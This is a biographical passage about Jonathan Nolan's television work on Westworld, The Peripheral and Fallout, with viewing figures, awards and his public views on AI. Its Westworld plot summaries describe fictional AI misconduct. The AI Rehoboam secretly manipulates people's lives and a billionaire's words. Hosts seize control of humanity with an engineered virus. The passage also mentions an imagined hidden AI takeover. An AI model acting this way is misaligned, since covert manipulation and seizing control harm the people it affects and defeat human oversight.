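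The story is less clear about when the hosts begin to feel. Ford concludes that suffering wakes them. But if Dolores really suffered during her years of loops, she could already feel, and at the end she gains the ability to reflect on herself, which is what Jaynes was writing about. In *Art of Darkness*, an interview for the Television Academy's magazine, Farmer describes the hosts at the end of the season as behaving like "lifelong victims of abuse". That description fits only if the hosts could already suffer before they awakened, as most viewers have surely assumed since the first episode.

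### What happened when the editors dulled the eyes

While editing, Nolan discovered how much that assumption depends on the actor's face. He and Joy had to decide how aware the hosts should seem. After shooting the pilot, they could still adjust this by choosing different takes or using visual effects to slow an actor's eye movements and responses. When they took a little of the light out of Wood's eyes or lengthened her pauses, the audience lost sympathy for the hosts. "You literally stop caring about the characters," Nolan told Fresh Air. So the hosts had to look more conscious than the plot required.

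This was a film-maker's observation, and Nolan did not describe any test that compared audiences. Still, it counts against using sympathy as a guide to which machines deserve it, because Dolores had the same lines, history and injuries in both versions. The guests make the opposite mistake, if it is one. They see the hosts bleed and look terrified, but feel nothing because someone has told them that the hosts are machines. Nolan was struck by how readily people extend empathy and by "their ability to take it away".

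Nolan and Joy told most of the actors only what they needed to know, and gave Wood odd instructions without explaining why. She eventually worked out that she was playing five distinct characters inside one host. Hopkins knew Ford's story from the start, but he received heavily redacted scripts until he insisted on complete ones.

### From the park to Rehoboam

In May 2018, during the second season, an interviewer for WBUR's *The Popularity Of 'Westworld' Points To Our Anxiety About AI* asked Nolan whether he expected AI to develop as it does in *Westworld*. "No, not at all," he answered, calling the series a flight of fancy and a parable. Joy thought an intelligence without a body was the greater danger, because people would trust it with their data and imagine that this had no consequences. Nolan said the world would be lucky to have robots like those Wood and Newton play to worry about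 instead of "your Facebook feed".

The second season had already moved in this direction. The park's owner, Delos, turns out to have secretly recorded guests for years so that it can copy their minds and sell them immortality. Dolores escapes to the mainland, and the third season (2020) mostly leaves the western setting to follow her in a near-future Los Angeles.

There, an AI called Rehoboam predicts the life of nearly every human being from the data that companies hold on them, then steers people to make its predictions come true. Caleb (Aaron Paul), a former soldier, keeps failing to get a better job. Dolores shows him that Rehoboam has forecast that he will kill himself and therefore steers opportunities away from him, which makes the suicide more likely. Such a forecast is hard to test because the forecaster helps bring about the result. When Dolores sends everyone their own file, riots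 break out.

Rehoboam has a lot in common with Samaritan, the AI that removes disruptive people in *Person of Interest*, but *Westworld* explicitly compares people to hosts by showing that humans have loops too. Even Engerraund Serac (Vincent Cassel), the billionaire who appears to control Rehoboam, is repeating words that it feeds him through an earpiece. He has become the kind of man Jaynes described, who hears a voice and obeys it. This is probably the season's best idea, though it doesn't arrive until the finale.

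The fourth season (2022) completes the reversal by putting hosts in control of humans. A host who has taken the identity of Charlotte Hale (Tessa Thompson), a Delos executive, infects humanity with an engineered virus that makes people obey sounds broadcast from towers. Christina, also played by Wood, writes what she believes are video game storylines, and real people act them out. The series ends with humanity close to extinction and Dolores about to run one last simulation of the park to see whether anything of human minds is worth keeping. Nolan and Joy meant to answer that question in a fifth season.

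### The reveries and AI research

Nolan held *Westworld*'s premiere in San Francisco, and OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman was among the technology executives who came. Nolan told Semafor in May 2025 that he had since spoken with people in AI who were "basing some of their ideas on the reveries". He wasn't sure "whether to react with alarm or feel flattered".

Semafor put it more strongly, writing that some AI labs had based new techniques on the way the hosts become conscious. Neither Nolan nor Semafor named a lab, researcher or technique, and Nolan's word is the only support given for the claim.

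The reveries would understandably appeal to AI researchers. A language model without added memory begins each conversation with no record of the last one, like a host after a wipe, and memory had become a major research topic by 2025. But the engineering is older than the show. In the early 1990s, researchers were already training programs on stored records of the programs' earlier attempts, a method called experience replay. The series may well have helped people picture or name something they were already trying to build, but nobody has shown that it gave them a method.

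### Violence, and a plot that lost people

Early in the first episode, the Man in Black drags Dolores into a barn, and the scene implies that he rapes her off screen. Fresh Air's interviewer, Sam Briger, suggested that the series was criticising the entertainment industry's use of sexual violence to attract viewers. Nolan agreed that it was meant to be critical. He said the hosts would come to ask the same questions about people that the series raises about its audience: "What is wrong with us? Why do we enjoy watching these things?" Joy said that most video games offer the same dark thrills and that she seeks out the few peaceful ones.

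James Poniewozik, the chief television critic of *The New York Times*, was less convinced, and wrote that the show questioned these impulses while indulging them. That seems fair. In the second episode, the park's head writer proudly presents a storyline with vivisection and self-cannibalism, and Ford rejects it as a collection of cheap thrills. The scene is a good joke about television writers, but the same episode also uses gunfights and nudity to attract viewers.

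Joy told WBUR that Westerns had rarely looked closely at their women, who tended to be either saints or sinners, and that telling the story through female hosts was a chance to examine that habit from the women's point of view. Dolores and Maeve start out as stock figures of the genre, the innocent daughter and the brothel madam, but come to drive the plot. Some viewers connected the second season with the #MeToo movement against sexual abuse, but Joy said the scripts were already finished when the movement began.

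The other complaint was that people could not follow the story. Boyle (2026), in *10 Years Ago Today*, blames an increasingly convoluted plot for the loss of viewers from the second season onwards. HBO's head of programming, Casey Bloys, conceded in 2018 that the show was not for "casual viewers". Some critics of the third season objected instead that when the show left the park, it also left behind the questions about consciousness that had made the characters interesting. Nolan has not backed down on complexity. In remarks quoted in The A.V. Club's *Jonathan Nolan still wants to finish Westworld*, he said that if the lesson was to make things simpler or less weird, "I don't want to learn that lesson."

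| Season | Broadcast | Episodes | Average US viewers, first broadcast | Rotten Tomatoes | Metacritic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | October – December 2016 | 10 | 1.82 million | 87% | 74 |
| 2 | April – June 2018 | 10 | 1.57 million | 86% | 76 |
| 3 | March – May 2020 | 8 | 0.81 million | 73% | 64 |
| 4 | June – August 2022 | 8 | 0.35 million | 75% | 64 |

These viewing figures leave out repeats and streaming. With those included, the first season averaged about 12 million viewers an episode, more than the first season of any earlier HBO series. But the 81 per cent fall between the first season and the fourth is far too large for a switch to streaming to explain. Much of the fall was probably due to the plot, but the waits between seasons also grew from 16 months to more than two years, which must have made it harder to remember which characters were secretly hosts. Critics' scores fell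 much less than the audience did, though Rotten Tomatoes counted only 57 reviews for the last season, compared with 384 for the first.

### Emmys, cancellation and an unfinished ending

*Westworld* received 54 Emmy nominations and won nine, according to the Television Academy's official record. Twenty-two came in 2017, 21 in 2018 and 11 in 2020, and the fourth season received none. Newton won for best supporting actress in a drama in 2018. The other eight awards were for make-up, hairstyling, sound mixing, visual effects and the show's interactive extras.

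Four of the nominations were Nolan's. He shared the nominations for best drama series in 2017 and 2018 as an executive producer. In 2017 he was also nominated for directing "The Bicameral Mind" and, with Joy, for writing it. He won none of these awards. *The Handmaid's Tale* won in all three categories in 2017.

HBO had hoped for a successor to *Game of Thrones*, its biggest hit. Bloys said in December 2016 that he expected to have *Westworld* "hopefully for many seasons to come". The fourth season's eight episodes cost at least $160 million, or about $20 million each, more than twice the cost of an episode in the first season. In October 2022 Nolan said that he and Joy were talking to HBO about a fifth and final season. HBO cancelled the show on 4 November but still paid the main cast for the unmade season.

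The couple's company, Kilter Films, responded that it had been a privilege to tell stories about the future of consciousness "before our AI overlords forbid us from doing so". In December HBO's parent company, which was cutting costs after a merger, removed the series from its streaming service. Free, ad-supported services carried it for a time. Nolan and Joy had signed a deal with Amazon in 2019 and already had another series under way there.

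In an April 2024 interview for *Westworld Creator Offers Hopeful Update*, Nolan said that he and Joy had had a plan from the beginning and would take any opportunity to finish the story. Soon afterwards *The Hollywood Reporter* asked whether they had plans to continue it elsewhere, and he answered, "Yes. 100 percent." GamesRadar+ presented this as a guarantee in *Westworld creator promises fans the show will "100%" be completed somehow*, but the rest of Nolan's answer was more modest. He called himself and Joy "completionists", pointed to the long wait for *Interstellar*, and said there was "still very much a desire to finish it".

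In May 2026, TheWrap's *‘Westworld’ Movie in the Works at Warner Bros. From Screenwriter David Koepp* reported that the studio was developing a remake of Crichton's film. The remake had no director yet, and the report did not mention any involvement by Nolan or Joy.

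## Kilter Films, Fallout and his public statements on AI

When HBO cancelled *Westworld* in November 2022, Nolan and Joy had been under contract to Amazon for three and a half years. They make their Amazon shows through Kilter Films, which was credited on *Person of Interest* and so dates from 2011 at the latest. It was Nolan's company then, and he now runs it with Joy.

The couple left Warner Bros. Television for Amazon in April 2019. They signed an overall deal, in which a studio pays producers a guaranteed sum to develop shows for it. Some press reports valued the deal at $150 million over five years, or $30 million a year, while others put it at around $20 million a year.

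Nolan has mostly worked on other people's scripts since then. He produced Joy's first film as a director, *Reminiscence* (2021), which lost money. He is also an executive producer of both series that Kilter has made for Amazon. He has no writing credit on either series, so their plots are weaker evidence of his views than those of *Person of Interest* or *Westworld*.

### *The Peripheral*

Amazon began developing *The Peripheral* in 2018, a year before the overall deal. Scott B. Smith, also a novelist, created the series, which is loosely based on a 2014 novel by William Gibson. Greg Plageman, Nolan's partner on *Person of Interest*, took over from Smith as showrunner in 2021.

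In 2032, Flynne Fisher (Chloë Grace Moretz), a gifted gamer in North Carolina, tries on a headset to play what seems to be an extremely realistic game set in London. She is actually operating a robot body, called a peripheral, in the real London of about 70 years later. A peripheral has no mind of its own, unlike a host in *Westworld*, but the Londoners behave rather like the park's guests. When they contact the past, they create a separate branch of history, so nothing they do there can change their own lives. A research institute tests its inventions on the people in Flynne's branch and deliberately speeds up the series of disasters that killed much of humanity in its own branch.

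The eight episodes cost about $175 million, or nearly $22 million each, and came out between 21 October and 2 December 2022. Reviews were mixed, with 78 per cent approval on Rotten Tomatoes and 57 out of 100 on Metacritic. Amazon renewed the series in February 2023 but cancelled it in August, after strikes by Hollywood's writers and actors had delayed production for months. The first season had ended on a cliffhanger, and the series was Nolan and Joy's second in less than a year to be cancelled before its story was finished.

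### *Fallout* and the company that sold the shelters

*Fallout* did much better. It is based on a series of role-playing video games that began in 1997, and Nolan was a keen player. The games' current developer, Bethesda Game Studios, had turned down several adaptation proposals since 2008. Nolan approached the company with his own idea, and Todd Howard, who had directed several of the games, liked it and knew Nolan's work on *Westworld*. The series tells a new story set in the world of the games, as Howard wanted. Amazon announced it in July 2020.

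The story takes place in an alternative history in which nuclear technology transformed America after the Second World War but the culture stayed much as it was in the 1950s. The United States and China fight over dwindling resources and destroy each other with nuclear weapons in 2077. Some Americans survive in underground shelters called Vaults. In 2296 Lucy MacLean (Ella Purnell), who has grown up in Vault 33, leaves it to find her kidnapped father in the ruins of Los Angeles. She meets Maximus (Aaron Moten), a junior member of a military order called the Brotherhood of Steel, and the Ghoul (Walton Goggins), a bounty hunter. The Ghoul was once a film star named Cooper Howard. Radiation has disfigured him and kept him alive for more than two centuries.

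Most of the satire concerns Vault-Tec, the company that built the shelters. Vault-Tec and other corporations designed each Vault as an experiment on its residents, who think they are preserving civilisation. Flashbacks show Cooper advertising the Vaults before the war while his wife, Barb (Frances Turner), rises through the company. In the first season's finale, he listens in on a meeting where executives worry that peace would ruin their business, and Barb suggests that Vault-Tec could drop the bomb itself.

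Lucy's own Vault is part of a management scheme. Vault-Tec froze its loyal junior staff in Vault 31 and has been thawing them, a few at a time, to run the two Vaults next door. Lucy's father, Hank (Kyle MacLachlan), is one of them. Their supervisor, a "senior junior vice president" named Bud Askins, survives as a brain on top of something like a robot vacuum cleaner. Vault-Tec also bought and suppressed research into cold fusion, which could have ended the energy shortage behind the war. It did so to protect its sales, whereas Bruce Wayne hides a fusion reactor in *The Dark Knight Rises* because he fears what people would do with it. The satire is fairly safe, since the villain is an invented company in an invented America, and Amazon has willingly funded it.

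AI has a much smaller part in the first season of Fallout than in Nolan's earlier series, and its role is mostly comic. The household robot Mr Handy has the manner of an English butler and the voice of the comedian Matt Berry. One Mr Handy harvests organs while remaining polite. Berry also plays Sebastian Leslie, the actor whose voice all these robots use. Filming began in July 2022, a year before Hollywood's actors went on strike, partly over the use of AI to copy performers.

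### Nolan's part in *Fallout*

Geneva Robertson-Dworet and Graham Wagner created *Fallout* and have been its showrunners since January 2022. Nolan directed the first three of the 16 episodes released so far, all from scripts by Robertson-Dworet and Wagner. He directed none of the second season, though Joy directed one of its episodes. Articles often overstate his role. Variety India's *Jonathan Nolan: 'Heath Ledger's Best Lines In 'The Dark Knight' Were Unplanned'*, an interview from a screening in Tokyo, calls him both creator and co-creator.

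Directing the opening episodes still gave him a good deal of influence. In *Jonathan Nolan Sees a Future for 'Ambitious, Cinematic' TV*, a summer 2024 interview with The Ankler, he explained that the first director sets the tone of a series, the technology the crew uses and the way people treat each other on set. He shot on 35mm film and, where he could, in real places, including a Namibian ghost town that the desert is slowly burying and a Utah airfield where American airmen had trained to drop the atomic bombs on Japan.

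*Fallout* is the closest Nolan has come to making a comedy, and he was nervous about getting the tone right. "For me, it was white knuckling the whole way through," he said. He credited Wagner with the show's sense of humour. The two were in Namibia, watching the comedian Jon Daly improvise as a travelling salesman of quack medicines, when they settled on describing the show as "Tarkovsky with jokes". They were referring to Andrei Tarkovsky, the Soviet director of *Solaris*, who made slow and solemn films.

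Part of the humour comes from setting extreme violence to cheerful old songs. Nolan told Variety India that this warm, hopeful music came from the height of the Cold War, when people were optimistic about the future. He left it to the audience to decide whether that optimism was justified.

### Audience, awards and later seasons

The first season of *Fallout* cost $153 million, about $19 million an episode. Nolan told The Ankler that at the time "the received wisdom was that this kind of show was done". Amazon said that 65 million people watched it in its first 16 days, making it Prime Video's second most-watched title ever, after *The Lord of the Rings: The Rings of Power*. The total had passed 100 million by October 2024. These are Amazon's own figures for a worldwide service, so they are not comparable with the American averages for *Person of Interest* and *Westworld*. But many people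 also went back to the games, including the 1997 original, which suggests that the interest was real.

| Season | Released | Episodes | Directed by Nolan | Rotten Tomatoes | Metacritic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 April 2024 | 8 | 3 | 93% | 73 |
| 2 | 16 December 2025 – 3 February 2026 | 8 | 0 | 96% | 73 |

Many critics called *Fallout* one of the best video game adaptations. Tim Cain, co-creator of the original game, praised the show's mood and defended it against players who accused it of contradicting the games. Some of their complaints were fair, because the writers moved an important town hundreds of miles without explaining why.

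The first season of *Fallout* received 16 Emmy nominations by The Ankler's count and 17 by others. Walton Goggins was nominated for best lead actor in a drama. As an executive producer, Nolan shared the nomination for best drama series, his third after two for *Westworld*. *Shōgun* won that award. *Fallout* won two Creative Arts Emmys, which mostly recognise technical work.

Production of the second season moved to California, which had offered a tax credit of $25 million. The main new character is Robert House (Justin Theroux), a robotics magnate who rules the Las Vegas Strip. In the opening episode, House tests a mind-control device on a man in a bar, and after the war Hank works on making it smaller. The fourth season of *Westworld* had a similar idea, with a virus instead of a device. The second season of *Fallout* also has a Deathclaw, one of the best-known monsters from the games. Nolan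 wanted it to be as physical as possible, so the workshop Legacy built what it could of the animal and digital artists added the rest.

Amazon ordered a third season in May 2025, seven months before the second came out. Moss (2026), in *Fallout season 3 gets major production update from star Walton Goggins*, reported on 30 October 2026 that production had finished, citing a video Goggins had posted of himself driving through the desert, captioned "Just took it off for the last time". He presumably meant his heavy make-up, but it was unclear whether he meant for this season or for good, as Amazon had not ordered a fourth. *Съёмки третьего сезона сериала Fallout официально завершились*, on the Russian games site PlayGround.ru, adds that cast members posted video from a wrap party and that there was still no exact premiere date. The new cast includes Aaron Paul, who played Caleb in *Westworld*.

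Nolan and Joy are attached as executive producers to *Wolfenstein*, another Amazon series based on games that Bethesda publishes. They are also listed for adaptations of the fantasy novel *Fourth Wing* and the 1980s cartoon *Jem and the Holograms*, both announced in 2026. Joy seems to be more closely involved in *Fourth Wing* than Nolan, since the headline announcing Amazon's order named her and the actor Michael B. Jordan but not him.

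### From robots to the people who use them

In 2014, Nolan predicted that human-level AI would arrive within ten years. From 2018 on, his public comments were more often about what people were already doing with AI.

Nolan gave an interview for *Do You Trust This Computer?*, a documentary by Chris Paine released in April 2018. The film dealt mainly with the dangers of AI and covered subjects from military drones to news feeds full of falsehoods. In its most quoted passage, Elon Musk, whom Nolan had consulted for *Person of Interest*, warned that a superintelligent machine could become an "immortal dictator". Musk also paid to make the film free to stream for a weekend. In May 2018, Nolan told a radio interviewer that he worried more about Facebook feeds than robots.

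He was more specific at the Sundance Film Festival on 23 January 2024. By then ChatGPT had been available for more than a year, and Hollywood's writers had held a strike lasting almost five months, partly over AI. According to Ornelas, Nolan said he was torn between wanting to protect people from the technology and being excited about what it could do. He thought whole categories of workers would lose their jobs and income, because much of what people do is digest information, which is what the new tools are for. This would put office workers, including script readers, at risk well before set builders.

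His strongest words were about public opinion. He said AI was already manipulating social media and public sentiment, and that this was "going to be a disaster". "I'm afraid of humans misusing or being misled by these technologies," he said, not of Evan Rachel Wood, who plays Dolores, as a robot. Misusing AI and being misled by it are separate problems. Someone who floods a social network with fake accounts is misusing AI, and a law or a company's rules might stop them. Someone who trusts a chatbot's confident but wrong answer has been misled even if nobody meant any harm, so there may be no one to punish. Nolan did not give examples of either problem or suggest a remedy. But manipulation by people is easier to check for than the hidden AI takeover he had imagined in 2015, because researchers can look for fake accounts and investigate who pays for them.

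### A new species, and a refusal

Sixteen months later, in May 2025, Nolan sounded more impressed by AI. He told Semafor that it had felt for a very long time like "the story of our time". He said people were living just "before the emergence of another sentient species on our planet", and that it was happening right now.

This is a bolder claim than his 2014 forecast, because a program could outperform people at every intellectual task without being sentient, or able to feel. There is no agreed way to find out whether a program is sentient, and Nolan did not say what had convinced him. His own experience of editing the hosts' eyes in *Westworld* is a good reason to distrust impressions of sentience.

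He didn't expect the new species to be hostile, or at least had long been bored with stories in which it is. He dated his interest in AI to 2006, when he remembers starting work on *Interstellar*. He thought the treacherous ship's computer had become a cliché, and wanted the audience to feel differently about the film's robots. "They're just the best of us, loyal, brave, consistent, smart," he told Semafor.

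At the end of the interview, the reporter asked Nolan whether he used AI to write screenplays or to give notes on them. He shuddered and said, "Oh God, no. That's crossing the Rubicon." He talked about the writers' strike and argued that any form of art requires human intention. The question covered notes as well as writing, so he apparently rejects using AI for either.

The argument from intention is strong against current software if one thinks, as many writers do, that chatbots have no intentions. It is harder to reconcile with the rest of the interview. If a sentient species is emerging, it may develop intentions of its own, and Nolan would then have to explain why only human intentions can produce art. The strike gives him a more practical objection that applies whether or not AI has intentions, which is that writers who let AI draft or judge scripts are helping studios to manage without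 writers.

He was more open to other uses of AI in film-making. At the Tokyo screening of *Fallout*'s second season, he agreed that the tools could be very exciting, especially for new creators, according to Variety India's paraphrase. He added that the best part of making films, for him, was being with many talented people, and that he expected film sets to look much the same in a few years as they had for the past century.

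Those two hopes are in tension. AI excites beginners mainly because it can supply what they can't afford, such as a crew, a location or a monster. If the tools become good enough for that, established studios will be tempted to use them for the same reason. Nolan can afford to have a workshop build a Deathclaw. He said in the same interview that his first memories of film-making are of Christopher working out how to animate plasticine one frame at a time. A child with that ambition now might well start with AI.

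### Laws and policies

Nolan does not appear to have publicly backed any particular law or policy on AI. He has campaigned on a different issue, the loss of film and television production and jobs from California. He told Variety India that "we" had spent a lot of time on this, and that he valued having a community of people in one place who were all obsessed with the same thing.

In September 2024, more than 125 people from the entertainment industry asked California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign SB 1047, an AI safety bill. It would have required developers of the most advanced AI models to share their safety plans with the state's attorney general and to be able to shut the models down. Developers could also have been liable for harm caused by their models. Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, and some Democrats in Congress argued that it could stifle innovation. Newsom vetoed it. Government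 Technology's *Celebrities Urge California Governor to Sign AI Safety Bill* names 18 of the people who signed the letter, including Nolan's former producing partner J.J. Abrams. It does not give the full list, so it does not show whether Nolan signed.

News about "Nolan" and AI rules usually concerns his brother Christopher, who became president of the Directors Guild of America in 2025. The guild has negotiated with the studios over AI, and in November 2026 Christopher praised both sides for agreeing on "excellent language and guardrails" (Lindsay, 2026, *Christopher Nolan Previews DGA's Next Phase of AI Protections*).
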